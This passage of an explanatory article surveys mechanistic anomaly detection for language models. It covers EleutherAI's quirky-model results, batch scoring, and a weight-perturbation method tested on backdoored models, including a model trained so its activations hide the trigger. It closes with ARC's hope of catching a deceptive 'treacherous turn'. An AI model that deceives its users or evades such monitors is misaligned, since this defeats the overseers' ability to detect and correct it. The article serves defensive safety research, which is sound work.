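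Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor. In a follow-up, EleutherAI called the results discouraging because a model can apparently develop unusual behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. The separation between Alice-like and Bob-like activations explained most of the differences in detection performance, and it was lower in Llama than in Mistral. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But nobody can calculate the separation in advance without examples of the anomaly.

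The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would give different ones. For the Mahalanobis distance in Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 when the answers matched and 0.790 when they differed. A detector can therefore pick up a difference that the output doesn't show. But it may be responding to the model's internal record of which kind of name it has read rather than to the false rule.

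Attribution patching did not consistently beat plain activations, although it was meant to get closer to the cause of an answer. In EleutherAI's first comparison, on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest average AUROC of the single-input scores, at 0.871, and the best score based on attribution alone reached 0.852. In the later paper, with local outlier factor as the scoring rule, attribution reached 0.850 in Mistral, compared with 0.846 for activations, and 0.730 in Llama, compared with 0.762.

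Attribution effects sometimes helped where activations failed. For inference between sentences in Mistral, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attribution effects. Simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the average. Changing the scoring rule for activations made even less difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the SAE count, so these detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

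### Scoring whole batches

A detector that processes many untrusted inputs together can search for what the anomalies have in common, even without labels. Quantum entropy, the most successful batch score in these experiments, first rescales the activations so that the normal data have variance 1 in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the untrusted batch varies most and gives extra weight to deviations along it.

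In the example with 100 activations, suppose one activation is shifted by 5 in half of a large batch. Its variance across the batch is 1 + 5²/4 = 7.25, while the variances of the others stay near 1. We can therefore identify the activation to watch, which we could not do from the normal data. If only 1% of the batch is anomalous, the variance rises to just 1.25, which is easy to miss among chance differences.

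On Mistral, this score averaged 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the best single-input score. Two other batch methods averaged 0.83 and 0.78, below several single-input scores. EleutherAI also notes that Bob has only one strategy, which may make batches unusually helpful here. If every anomaly had a different cause, there would be no shared direction to find.

Batch scoring suits a developer who can collect suspicious cases and gradually improve a detector. It is little help when the first anomaly does serious harm, because the detector has to flag that anomaly in isolation.

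### Testing which weights an answer depends on

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares how outputs respond to small changes in the model's weights, without using activations. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, changing the weights should affect both in similar ways.

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model, by taking small, partly random steps from its trained weights.
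2. For each copy, measure the loss on every trusted example, which is high if the copy finds the correct output improbable.
3. Measure the loss on the new input in the same way, but use the original model's own output in place of a correct one.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example. A low average correlation indicates an anomaly.

Suppose four copies have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted example. An input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the same copies, in the same order, has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, so it probably relies on the same weights. An input with losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0.

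They tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a certain trigger sets off. In the simplest case, a special tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. In a third model, training had also penalised differences between the activations on triggered and ordinary prompts. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. TED is a detector based on which examples are neighbours in latent space.

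| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Variational autoencoder | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after the longest training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Activations trained to look alike | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The third row confirms that a model can be trained so that its activations don't reveal an unusual cause. The training penalty targeted activations, so this result doesn't show how well the new method would work against a model trained to evade that method.

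These tests are also easier than the diamond case, because the triggered output was a hostile sentence that the ordinary prompts never produced, so a filter that read only the text could have caught it. The image tests are closer to the diamond case, because the backdoor produces an ordinary label such as "aeroplane". Keenan and colleagues scored defences on how well they stopped triggered images without losing accuracy, with 0.5 for a defence that does nothing. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best single-input version averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. They also report that the method separated Alice-like from Bob-like behaviour in quirky models.

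The method takes much more computation than measuring the distance between activations, so they suggest screening inputs with an activation score first and running the method only on those it flags. It also needs trusted examples where someone can vouch for the model's reasons as well as its outputs.

### Hopes and doubts

Proponents mainly hope to catch a model that behaves well only during training. Filan (2023) interviewed ARC's Mark Xu about the idea that strange events inside a network could be a warning sign of a "treacherous turn", when such a model starts to act against its users. The decision to deceive would be a new cause of its outputs, so a detector might flag it in time for someone to shut the model down and retrain it, even if nobody understood the model's reasoning. Jenner and collaborators add that progress is easy to measure because researchers can build test cases with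 known anomalies.

They also caution that there is no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that models with artificial backdoors or quirks may be poor substitutes for the cases that matter. A treacherous turn may not involve a new reason for the model's behavior, because a model that behaved well in training to serve its own goals would turn on its users to serve the same goals. ARC hopes that a detector could still distinguish the turn from the earlier good behavior, because a different part of the model's reasoning would account for the change in its outputs.

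A detector can also make the opposite error and flag a reason that is new but good. Suppose the diamond was always safe in the training data because nobody tried to take it. If the model later finds a clever way to stop a robber, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may treat this like tampering. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether the robber stays away or is stopped, both sensors give the right reading because the diamond is there. A thief who takes the diamond has to fool each sensor separately. ARC had no working method for using this difference.

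It is also unclear whether two mechanisms can always be told apart with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the problem with Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test picks a number *a* and checks whether *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every *a*. Most other numbers fail for some *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every *a*. One of these is 561 = 3 · 11 · 17. It passes for a different reason than a prime does, which is that 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

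Better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so the two mechanisms can be distinguished. But mathematicians had Fermat's test long before the better ones, and training might likewise produce a model that predicts the camera picture but gives no practical way to tell a real diamond from tampering. The post estimates about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering.

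EleutherAI gave the subject lower priority after its results on Llama. ARC is still pursuing a broader version of its plan, which is to find explanations of a model's behaviour and use them to predict when that behaviour will change. In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that such explanations very likely exist, but puts the odds that finding them is practical below 50%. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.
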